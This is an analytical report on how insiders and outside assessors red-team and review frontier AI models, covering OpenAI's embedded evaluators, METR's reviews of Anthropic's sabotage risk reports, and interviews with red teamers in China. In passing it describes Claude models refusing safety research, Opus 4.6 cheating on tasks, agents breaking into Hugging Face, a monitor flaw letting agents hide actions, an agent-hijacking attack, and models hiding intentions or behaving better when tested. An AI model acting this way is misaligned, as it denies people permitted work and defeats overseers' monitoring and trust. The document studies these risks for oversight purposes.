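A developer can ask the engineers who built a product to attack it, set up a separate team of employees, or contract the work to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how its members usually combine these approaches. Employees first test whether a new model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer adds safeguards and employees test those too. Outsiders may join at either stage to confirm the employees' work, to test the model with their own methods, or to supply skills the developer lacks. The developer decides when to call them in and how much to show them.

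Of these jobs, confirming someone else's work can come closest to questioning assumptions. The forum describes reviewers who check whether a test assumes a certain level of skill in users, and whether the argument for a model's safety has unstated premises. Such a reviewer would read the test plan for the tenants' chatbot and might notice that every prompt is in English. An outsider who attacked the chatbot with her own prompts might never see the plan.

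OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar arrangements, in which outside organisations test early versions of a model before release or review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try the model on tasks from their own field. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its estimate of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. OpenAI changed its method in response, published which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Publishing this kind of response gives an objection a good chance of staying on record even when the developer disagrees with it.

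OpenAI's outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It offers them all payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Assessors who hope for more work still have a reason to be tactful, as the auditors in Gujarat did. OpenAI explains these terms in detail but does not say in the same account who its own testers report to, so readers cannot tell whether those testers answer to an executive who wants to release the model.

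Some outsiders depend less on the developer for money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. The team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI credited the team's mix of expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents.

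A rival developer can also act as the outsider. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. A rival has little reason to be lenient, but its engineers may share many of the developer's assumptions about how to test a model.

In August 2025 OpenAI also invited the public to take part, offering $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, asked who decides what counts as evidence in such a contest and which risks deserve attention. Because the prizes were for vulnerabilities, a contestant who thought the release rested on a false premise might have had nothing to submit.

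*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators could often only question a model and read its answers, and had days rather than weeks to do so. Two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper suggests that developers appoint an employee to coordinate with evaluators. This would save time but could give that employee a great deal of influence over what evaluators hear.

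### What red teamers in China described

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI. Five belonged to red teams inside technology companies, three were engineers who doubled as red teamers, and one was a product manager. Two worked for firms that attack other organisations' systems under contract. The other six were five university researchers and an outside expert on crisis management. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

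Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it as happening just before release. By then, acting on an objection to a basic design choice requires expensive rework. If someone questions the chatbot's English-only plan in the first month, the launch team can change a few documents, but in the last week the same question could lead to new tests, new support staff and a missed launch date.

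Some red teams worked from fixed lists. One interviewee tested a program that writes comments on social media posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those words. The crisis expert, who was testing a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat the terms. Although he was an outsider, his instructions gave him little reason to ask whether the list covered the right dangers.

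In computer security, a red team attacks a system and a blue team defends it, but several interviewees did both. One simulated attacks, wrote up the results and suggested improvements to other departments. Another's team looked for faults in an app and worked out where and how to fix them. Doing both jobs gives testers a better understanding of the system. It may also draw them towards faults they know how to repair, which seldom include false assumptions about who will use a product.

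One researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. This fits the theory that colleagues share blind spots, but he worked at a university, so this was an outsider's opinion.

Two interviewees described managers who wanted the red team to lose. On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that the team should let the defending blue team win, to avoid trouble later. In the other case, a red team attacking weather prediction software got in through a back door, paused sensors linked to the AI system and generated false disaster reports. The blue team had no way to fix the flaw. Managers at first thought the reports might help promote the product on social media, but then, the red teamer said, they furiously ordered a halt because they wanted the blue team to win.

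Both of these red teamers worked for contractors, but being outsiders did not protect them. They were technically independent, but managers could still restrain or stop their attacks. In the weather case, the team had noticed the fault and the managers knew about it, so a more varied team would not have solved the problem.

One contractor in the study also formed something close to a mixed team by recruiting unusually aggressive users and placing them among its professional red teamers. Ren and colleagues did not compare this team's findings with those of a team without users, so the effect of adding users is unknown.

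Mixing professions also caused problems. An engineer in the study had worked on a therapy chatbot with psychologists, who suggested using standard psychological questionnaires. Users were confused or annoyed when an AI gave them these questionnaires. The psychologists knew about therapy but not about how people behave with a chatbot. Similarly, a visitor from the housing charity might know how tenants talk on the telephone but be wrong about what they type.

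Interviews can show that a pressure exists, but not how common it is. Ren and colleagues recruited through professional and social networks and asked early interviewees to suggest others, so the people they spoke to may have had similar experiences. The managers in the weather case did not give their side. They might have described an attack that endangered a working service. Nobody compared what the red teams noticed with what they wrote down, so the study cannot show whether employees withhold more than outsiders do. Companies in other countries may work differently.

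### From a promise to a pilot

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to have independent evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access".

These evaluators are embedded assessors: they work inside a developer but for another organisation, unlike the "embedded" reviewers in the Space Shuttle committee's scheme.

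Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued that tests of a finished model come too late to catch harm that occurs inside the company during development. It also argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Testers who see only the finished chatbot cannot ask the launch team to explain its decisions, including its choice of English.

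OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the system.

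The pilot shows that outsiders with inside access can find faults that employees have missed or left unfixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the vulnerabilities in the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not reveal on their own what had been removed. A researcher who counted the challenges in that summary would therefore underestimate how many the evaluators had raised.

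*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI would let outside groups test a model before it was finished, but that the company had not named the groups or set terms.

### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table combines terms from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) with those quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Alignment here means whether a model acts as its developers intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards for its answers.

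| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to records and versions of the model from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it; a broader review of monitoring is still under discussion |
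| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a plan for about eight more in early 2027; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's task seems the most likely to produce dissenting assumptions, because reviewing coverage involves looking for what OpenAI did not think to test. Apollo's task is more tightly defined. It will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine human control and that models have not attempted this during use inside the company. If Apollo rejects one of these claims, it will contradict a premise of OpenAI's case for safety, but it has less room to challenge premises outside the four.

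None of the agreements creates a full mixed team. OpenAI's employees can give Apollo information, but Apollo's staff write the report and reach its conclusions. Goodfire comes closest, since it will help OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal may indicate that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy it, which makes Goodfire's relationship with the company it is assessing unusual.

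### Who may speak to the assessors

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

Under the rules thezvi quotes, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be left out of the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

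Suppose the chatbot's developer had the same rules and one of its engineers doubted the English-only plan. If she was not on the approved list, she could discuss her doubt with a visiting assessor only with the company's knowledge. If she did mention it, the assessor could confirm it by counting the languages in the test set. But if she said that the head of the launch had told everyone not to raise the subject, there might be no document to prove it, and the assessor could publish this embarrassing fact only after the company confirmed it.

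The restrictions have a legitimate purpose. CNA notes that AI companies worry assessors could take trade secrets to rivals, especially if the assessors work for several developers. Charnock and colleagues accept that such leaks are possible, but think companies can probably manage the risk with methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, escorts and records of which files a visitor opens. A company can use all of these methods without choosing whom a visitor interviews.

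### The critics and OpenAI's reply

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, includes objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

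Assessors with access to Slack could find doubts that employees had shared with one another but never put in a report. For example, the engineer might have written to a colleague months earlier that the trial logs contained Portuguese. But if employees knew that assessors were reading their messages, some might move awkward conversations elsewhere.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI accepts that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi, who welcomed the agreements as a start, objected that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

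OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. These procedures loosen the rules, but OpenAI still learns who wants to talk.

The disagreement with Apollo became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for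 more.

Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. It is therefore hard to tell where the limit lies. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, so its reports should make the dispute easier to judge.

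### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, 2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

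OpenAI disputed that the dismissals would discourage cooperation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Both accounts of the dismissals could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about sensitive information by telling an evaluator too much. The disagreement would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and whether dismissal was a fair penalty.

For the remaining employees, the perceived reason may matter as much as the actual one. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, and it doesn't show how many people felt that way. But if the fear is common, outsiders will hear less from the people who know most about the project's weak points, including some on the approved list.

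The case also shows a disadvantage of relying on a single contact. If the chatbot's developer dismissed the engineer who had been answering the charity visitor's questions, the visitor would lose her only contact on the project, and other engineers would have to decide whether it was safe to answer her questions instead.

### Anthropic, Accenture and commercial ties

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to watch training and speak to staff. If Anthropic does this, the evaluators will be able to hear employees' doubts more easily than Apollo can at OpenAI.

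The main objection is to Accenture's financial ties with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. If its findings damaged the relationship, Accenture could lose that other business as well as its assessment fee.

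Anthropic defended direct payment on the grounds that the work was urgent and there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It said that in the long term the money should come from a common pool or from governments. A pool would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat trial, but it would address only part of the objection because the joint business group would remain.

Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which METR and other nonprofits would fund their own work. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Not every assessor can raise that much, and even METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. An unpaid assessor still needs the developer to grant it access.

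### How independent each arrangement is

The table assesses these arrangements against the three kinds of independence and shows where each seems most likely to lose a dissenting assumption. These are judgements based on published terms and a few interviews.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Where an objection is most likely to be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers test their own product | None | None | None | Nobody notices the assumption, or the person who does keeps quiet |
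| A separate team of employees | Partial | Depends on whom the team reports to | Weak | The team comes in late or works from a fixed list, so nobody looks for the assumption |
| A hired contractor | Strong | Weak if the client can stop the test | Weak | Managers stop the work before the team records its objection in full |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Mostly strong | Limited by agreed scopes and staff lists | Varies; METR has refused payment before | Employees hold the doubt but do not tell the assessors |
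| Accenture at Anthropic | Apparently strong | Unclear | Weak | The assessors soften a finding that could harm the partnership |

OpenAI's embedded assessors are probably freer than the Chinese contractors to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but they still need employees to tell them where to look. A developer could make this easier by letting any employee talk to the assessors about safety in confidence, while keeping its rules on copying code and documents. In the chatbot case, the engineer could then take her doubt about English to the charity visitor without first asking the head of the launch.

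## Insiders and outsiders reviewing the same AI system

Occasionally an internal group and an outside group examine the same AI system and both record what they think is wrong. These reviews are the nearest thing to a paired comparison of red teams, though nobody has run one as an experiment. The best documented ones come from Anthropic, which in 2025 asked one of its own teams and the nonprofit METR to criticise a report on the dangers of its models.

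### One report and three groups of people

The report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as tampering with safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, announced its conclusion: the risk that such actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was very low, but not negligible. The report deals mainly with Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) rested the conclusion partly on three claims:

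- The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Four people wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote the internal review, and METR wrote the external one. The Stress-Testing team is a separate team within Anthropic, so the two reviews don't compare a same-project team with a mixed one. The four people who wrote the report were the closest to a same-project team, but their job was to make the argument rather than attack it.

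Even so, the authors overturned some of their own assumptions. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalls that they had expected to give three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that the company would catch it if it tried. None was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, for example, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The authors instead described nine routes to catastrophe and argued separately that the risk from each was low. Bowman also mentions a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the routes.

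Insiders can evidently find neglected assumptions when they have to write out an argument in full. But the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people, far more effort than most red teams can put in.

### What METR objected to

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains 12 objections. METR called an objection minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and critical if it would probably change the main conclusion. It found no critical issues. The last column of the table separates objections that contradict something Anthropic relied on from requests for a clearer explanation. This division is a matter of judgement, and METR did not make it.

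| METR's objection | Severity | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The model could hide harmful aims without first reasoning about it in writing | Significant | Disputes a premise |
| The model might recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, and behave better as a result | Significant | Disputes a premise |
| Anthropic does not explain how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage | Significant | Asks for detail |
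| A harmful model might gain by pretending to be less capable | Minor | Disputes a premise |
| Being easy to trick says little about how well a model handles complex tasks | Minor | Disputes a premise |
| With expensive supporting software, the model might reliably do hour-long programming tasks | Minor | Disputes a premise |
| Catching a model with an obvious planted flaw says little about catching a subtle one | Minor | Disputes a premise |
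| Training may have taught the model to cheat and conceal it, and the evidence against this is weak | Minor | Disputes a premise |
| A model could do harm by steering safety research, as well as by spoiling experiments | Minor | Disputes a premise |
| It is unclear which evidence matters most | Minor | Asks for detail |
| The second claim does not define "complex" tasks precisely | Minor | Asks for detail |
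| Anthropic does not describe the training that supposedly makes faking incompetence difficult | Minor | Asks for detail |

On this reading, eight of the 12 are dissenting assumptions. One concerns the experiment in which teams at Anthropic searched for a hidden objective that colleagues had planted in a model. Anthropic cited the teams' success as a reason to trust its methods. METR found it unsurprising that the teams, especially those with access to the training data, had caught behaviour so broad and easy to trigger.

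METR's main disagreement was about what it called "instinctual" reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on reading this text for signs of bad intentions. METR thought a model could learn to conceal such intentions out of habit, much as a person can avoid a subject without deciding to each time, and the text would then not reveal them. This slightly lowered METR's confidence that the risk was very low, but it still accepted that conclusion, mainly because of experience with earlier models and the model's limited abilities.

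The internal reviewers accepted the conclusion too. Bowman says they checked the report's facts, analyzed many of the results themselves and disagreed with some of the framing. He describes METR's review in almost the same way. The authors largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern in them.

### An answer that changed

Early in its review, METR showed what an outsider can contribute by sending Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to stop mentioning bad intentions without removing them, which would falsely reassure anyone monitoring the reasoning.

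METR reports that Anthropic at first described the amount of such pressure as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The authors then revised parts of the report. Anthropic acknowledged that staff had misunderstood one another about this, and that the misunderstanding surfaced only through METR's questions. It has since moved away from this kind of training in newer models.

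The relevant facts had been inside the company all along. According to Bowman, the Stress-Testing team had access to the same information as the authors, but access helps little if someone has no reason to doubt the standard answer. The episode resembles a hidden profile, except that the person with the missing fact may not have been in either group of reviewers.

It is unclear whether METR's position as an outsider mattered or only its list of questions. METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, so an internal team could have copied the questions and sent them around the company. But an internal reviewer might have accepted the first answer more readily, with less reason to ask a fellow employee for proof. No one has tried having an internal team ask the same questions, so both explanations remain possible.

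To check the accuracy of the company's answers, METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. This gave METR more freedom than Apollo, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, later had with a staff list drawn up by OpenAI. But METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, which is reassuring but only weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

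### Why matching the two lists would not settle the question

Anthropic published both reviews, so readers can check which objections appear in both, but the overlap is difficult to interpret because Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal review soon after METR began. METR may have repeated some points because it had just read them, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. It may also have left out points the internal team had already covered, which would make them look less alike. Capture-recapture estimates, which depend on the overlap between two lists, would be unreliable here for the same reason.

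The published lists also include only the issues that remained after two months of discussion. An earlier version of METR's review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, compared with 9 and 3 in the final one. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. METR also raised some points in conversation or other messages, which Anthropic addressed too. Counting only the published objections would therefore miss more than half of those METR raised.

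The same thing probably happened to the internal reviewers' objections, perhaps to a greater extent, because a colleague can settle a point with the authors in casual conversation without anyone writing it down. A short internal review could therefore mean that insiders had few doubts or that the authors had already acted on the doubts they raised.

The comparison is further complicated because Anthropic acknowledges in an appendix that many of its test prompts contain signs that they are not real use, which makes the tests less reliable. This is close to METR's objection about models that recognise tests. But the passage also describes work on newer models, so Anthropic probably revised it while the reviews were under way. The admission could be a doubt Anthropic had from the start or a concession to one of the reviewers.

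The two groups had different information as well as different employers. METR had its own measurements of what Claude models can do, and it had permission to discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo, which had tested that version. If METR raised an objection that the Stress-Testing team did not, the cause might be METR's extra information, its independence or the different habits of the individuals involved.

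### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated the exercise in February 2026 for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its Stress-Testing team received the unredacted text before the outside reviewers did, and METR again saw a draft of the internal review. Insiders may therefore have already removed some weaknesses from the report METR reviewed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains 8 significant and 15 minor objections to the 11 February version of the report. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor objections in a second review, which covered the 3 March version.

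| Report reviewed | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |

These numbers are rough, because a different reviewer could divide the same criticisms into 15 items or 30. One of the significant objections in 2026, that the evidence for a claim does not add up, partly repeats the objections beside it, and another covers three routes to catastrophe. METR (2026) recommends reading the February review because it covers the report as METR first received it. A study of dissent should prefer that version for the same reason.

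METR again accepted the overall conclusion, but with more reservations. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model could not hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. It said it was more confident in the conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Some of this doubt came from METR's own data. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The comparison is loose because METR used different equipment and checks for the two models, but it gave METR a reason to suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed other bad behaviour.

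Another objection concerns dissent among Anthropic's own employees. To show that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. METR noticed that, according to another document Anthropic published with the model, three of the 16 had originally called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

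The five may have misread the question, in which case the follow-up corrected a mistake. METR worried that being singled out had put pressure on them, though it was very unsure how much this mattered and classed the issue as minor. Either way, the case is a useful warning for studies of red teams, because a reader of the risk report would have concluded that everyone agreed, even though five insiders had dissented and the company had recorded it. If three of the chatbot's engineers doubted the English-only plan in a survey and withdrew their doubts after talking with the head of the launch, the final count of dissenters would also be zero.

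METR withdrew three other objections, all minor, after Anthropic privately gave it information that was not in the report. It also downgraded from significant to minor an objection about whether training had rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic's automated scan for such rewards had failed on 4% of the training tasks, but staff had checked by hand that these tasks did not look worse than the rest. This suggests that outsiders raise some objections because they do not know about work that insiders have already done. Such objections can still be useful, because other readers will have the same doubts.

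In one answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out a secret task unnoticed was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

### A reviewer who comes back

Among factory auditors and medical device inspectors, familiarity was associated with worse detection of problems. METR was a returning reviewer by 2026 but shows little sign of this. It raised more significant objections in its second review, although the model and the report were different, so the numbers do not measure its strictness.

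Familiarity with the 2025 report even helped METR catch an omission in the 2026 report. The 2025 report had listed conditions that would have to remain true for its conclusion to apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model on a large scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The 2026 report left this condition out, which METR called a significant issue. A newcomer could have thought of the condition independently, but METR only had to remember it from the earlier report.

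METR objected in both years that a model might behave well because it recognised that it was being tested. In 2025 this was one of three significant issues, and in 2026 it was part of METR's main disagreement. Test recognition could be the most important weakness in both reports, but it could also be the subject METR's staff know best. A third reviewer might find something that neither METR nor the Stress-Testing team has thought to look for.

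METR came closest to rejecting a conclusion when it reviewed a different Anthropic report from February 2026, on the danger that AI could speed up AI research too fast for anyone to control. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the reviewers would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if they had had only the evidence in the original report, but more evidence had appeared since. They also recommended a larger staff survey with differently framed questions and more finely graded answers.

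METR could say this in public, but it was not fully independent of Anthropic. Bowman describes it as having no financial relationship with the company, so its financial independence looks strong. Its managerial independence was weaker, because in 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the sabotage report. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR's only change was to reword one minor issue to reveal less about how the company had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of confidential details.

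### Rivals and government institutes

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in addition to testing their own. Anthropic says it used simulated high-stakes situations to look for the most worrying things OpenAI's models might try to do if given the chance. It did not try to estimate how often such chances would arise in real use. Anthropic valued the exercise partly as a way for developers to compare notes on designing such tests.

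The exchange compared the two companies' tests as much as their staff. If Anthropic's staff found a fault in an OpenAI model that OpenAI had missed, OpenAI's staff might also have found it with Anthropic's tests. The chatbot's developer could learn whether the tests or the people made the difference by having its own engineers run the visitors' tests before the visitors did.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation devised an attack on ChatGPT Agent, which is a clearer example of outsiders finding something that insiders had not. OpenAI's employees knew the product's protections best, which may have made it easier for them to assume the protections would hold. But the government team also had unusual expertise, and nobody knows whether an equally skilled team of employees would have missed the attack.

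In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They placed the models in simulations as research assistants at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage, which agrees with the view of Anthropic's staff that such behaviour was unlikely. But two Claude models, one of them a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research.

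In a passage of the Opus 4.6 report that METR quotes, Anthropic's staff wrote that the refusals had not been a significant obstacle in their own research but had been especially common in the institute's tests. They added that Opus 4.6 refused much less often than earlier models. Insiders and outsiders noticed the same fault but disagreed about its importance, perhaps because the institute's scenarios differed from the employees' everyday work. A comparison that checked only whether both groups had reported the fault would miss this disagreement.

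### What another internal team might have found

A second list of objections almost always contains something new, whoever writes it, as the usability specialists' lists showed. Two more people from the Stress-Testing team would presumably also have added objections to Anthropic's reports. The number of objections METR added is therefore a poor measure of the value of outsiders. Asking whether another internal team could have made a particular finding is more informative.

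| METR's finding | Could another internal team have made it? |
|---|---|
| Training may have discouraged the model from writing about bad intentions | Yes, if it had questioned the standard answer; the facts were inside the company |
| Opus 4.6 cheated more often than its predecessor in METR's tests | Not with the same evidence, since METR ran the tests |
| Five employees had changed their survey answers | Yes, since Anthropic had published the original answers, but a colleague might have found it awkward to suggest that someone had pressed them |
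| The 2026 report left out a condition from 2025 | Yes, if someone had compared the two reports |

Only the discovery of the cheating clearly depended on what METR brought with it. Employees could have found the other three problems, and some may have noticed them and said so in private. METR is also a specialist organisation that Anthropic invited to do this work, so an outsider with less experience of AI might have found none of the four.

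The first finding is also the best argument in these cases for including both insiders and outsiders on a team. METR asked about the training but could not find the answer without Anthropic's staff, who had the means to look but had not seen a reason to. Similarly, the visitor from the housing charity could ask whether anyone had checked which languages tenants use, and an engineer with access to the trial logs could count them.

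## How to measure the effect of composition

Anthropic and METR did not design their reviews to compare insiders with outsiders. A researcher who wanted to compare them would first have to decide what to count, and that choice could determine which team looks better. Suppose a same-project team and a mixed team, each with four members, review the tenants' chatbot. The researcher planted eight false premises in the project's brief when the project began, and she knows that eight other premises are sound. The table gives invented results.

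| Measure | Same-project team | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the report | 30 | 18 |
| Distinct dissenting assumptions | 6 | 11 |
| Distinct dissenting assumptions that coders rate as serious | 4 | 4 |
| Planted false premises challenged, out of 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Sound premises challenged, out of 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Changes to the project within a month | 5 | 2 |

### What each count can get wrong

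The same-project team wrote the longer report because its engineers made a separate entry for every hostile prompt that worked. A raw count depends on how finely people divide their findings, which is also a problem for METR's issue counts. In a raw count, a weak filter or a complaint about the launch date also counts as much as a challenge to the English-only plan.

Coders can correct for this by merging duplicates and picking out the dissenting assumptions. They should not know which team wrote an entry, so someone else should first rewrite every entry in neutral words, removing phrases such as "callers to our helpline" that would identify the team. Two coders should then work separately and report how often they agreed.

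A high rate of agreement between coders can be misleading. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, had assistants who did not know how each group had worked remove repeated ideas from the groups' lists. Two assistants agreed on whether the ideas were the same in 99.64% of pairs. But a list of 80 ideas contains 3,160 pairs, nearly all of them obviously different, so this rate allows about 11 disputed pairs. Researchers should also report how much the two coders' final counts differ.

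Adding up severity ratings can let many trivial objections outweigh one serious one, which the ratings are meant to prevent. Averaging them penalises a team for adding a minor but valid point. Diehl and Stroebe found this problem in earlier research on brainstorming. The six studies that added up quality ratings all favoured the same kind of group, while those that averaged them gave inconsistent results. It is better to count the objections rated above a threshold set in advance. The raters should not include the head of the launch, who may sincerely regard any challenge to her plan as minor.

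Researchers who plant flaws know how many planted flaws there are to find. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) trace the idea to a 1972 proposal by Mills for testing software. They also report an objection by Musa and others that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. One remedy is to put back developers' real mistakes, as researchers did in the NASA experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed.

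With a same-project team, the researcher has to plant a false premise in the chatbot's documents before the engineers start work, so that they build on it and have a chance to stop noticing it. If she adds it just before the review, they may spot it simply because it is new to them.

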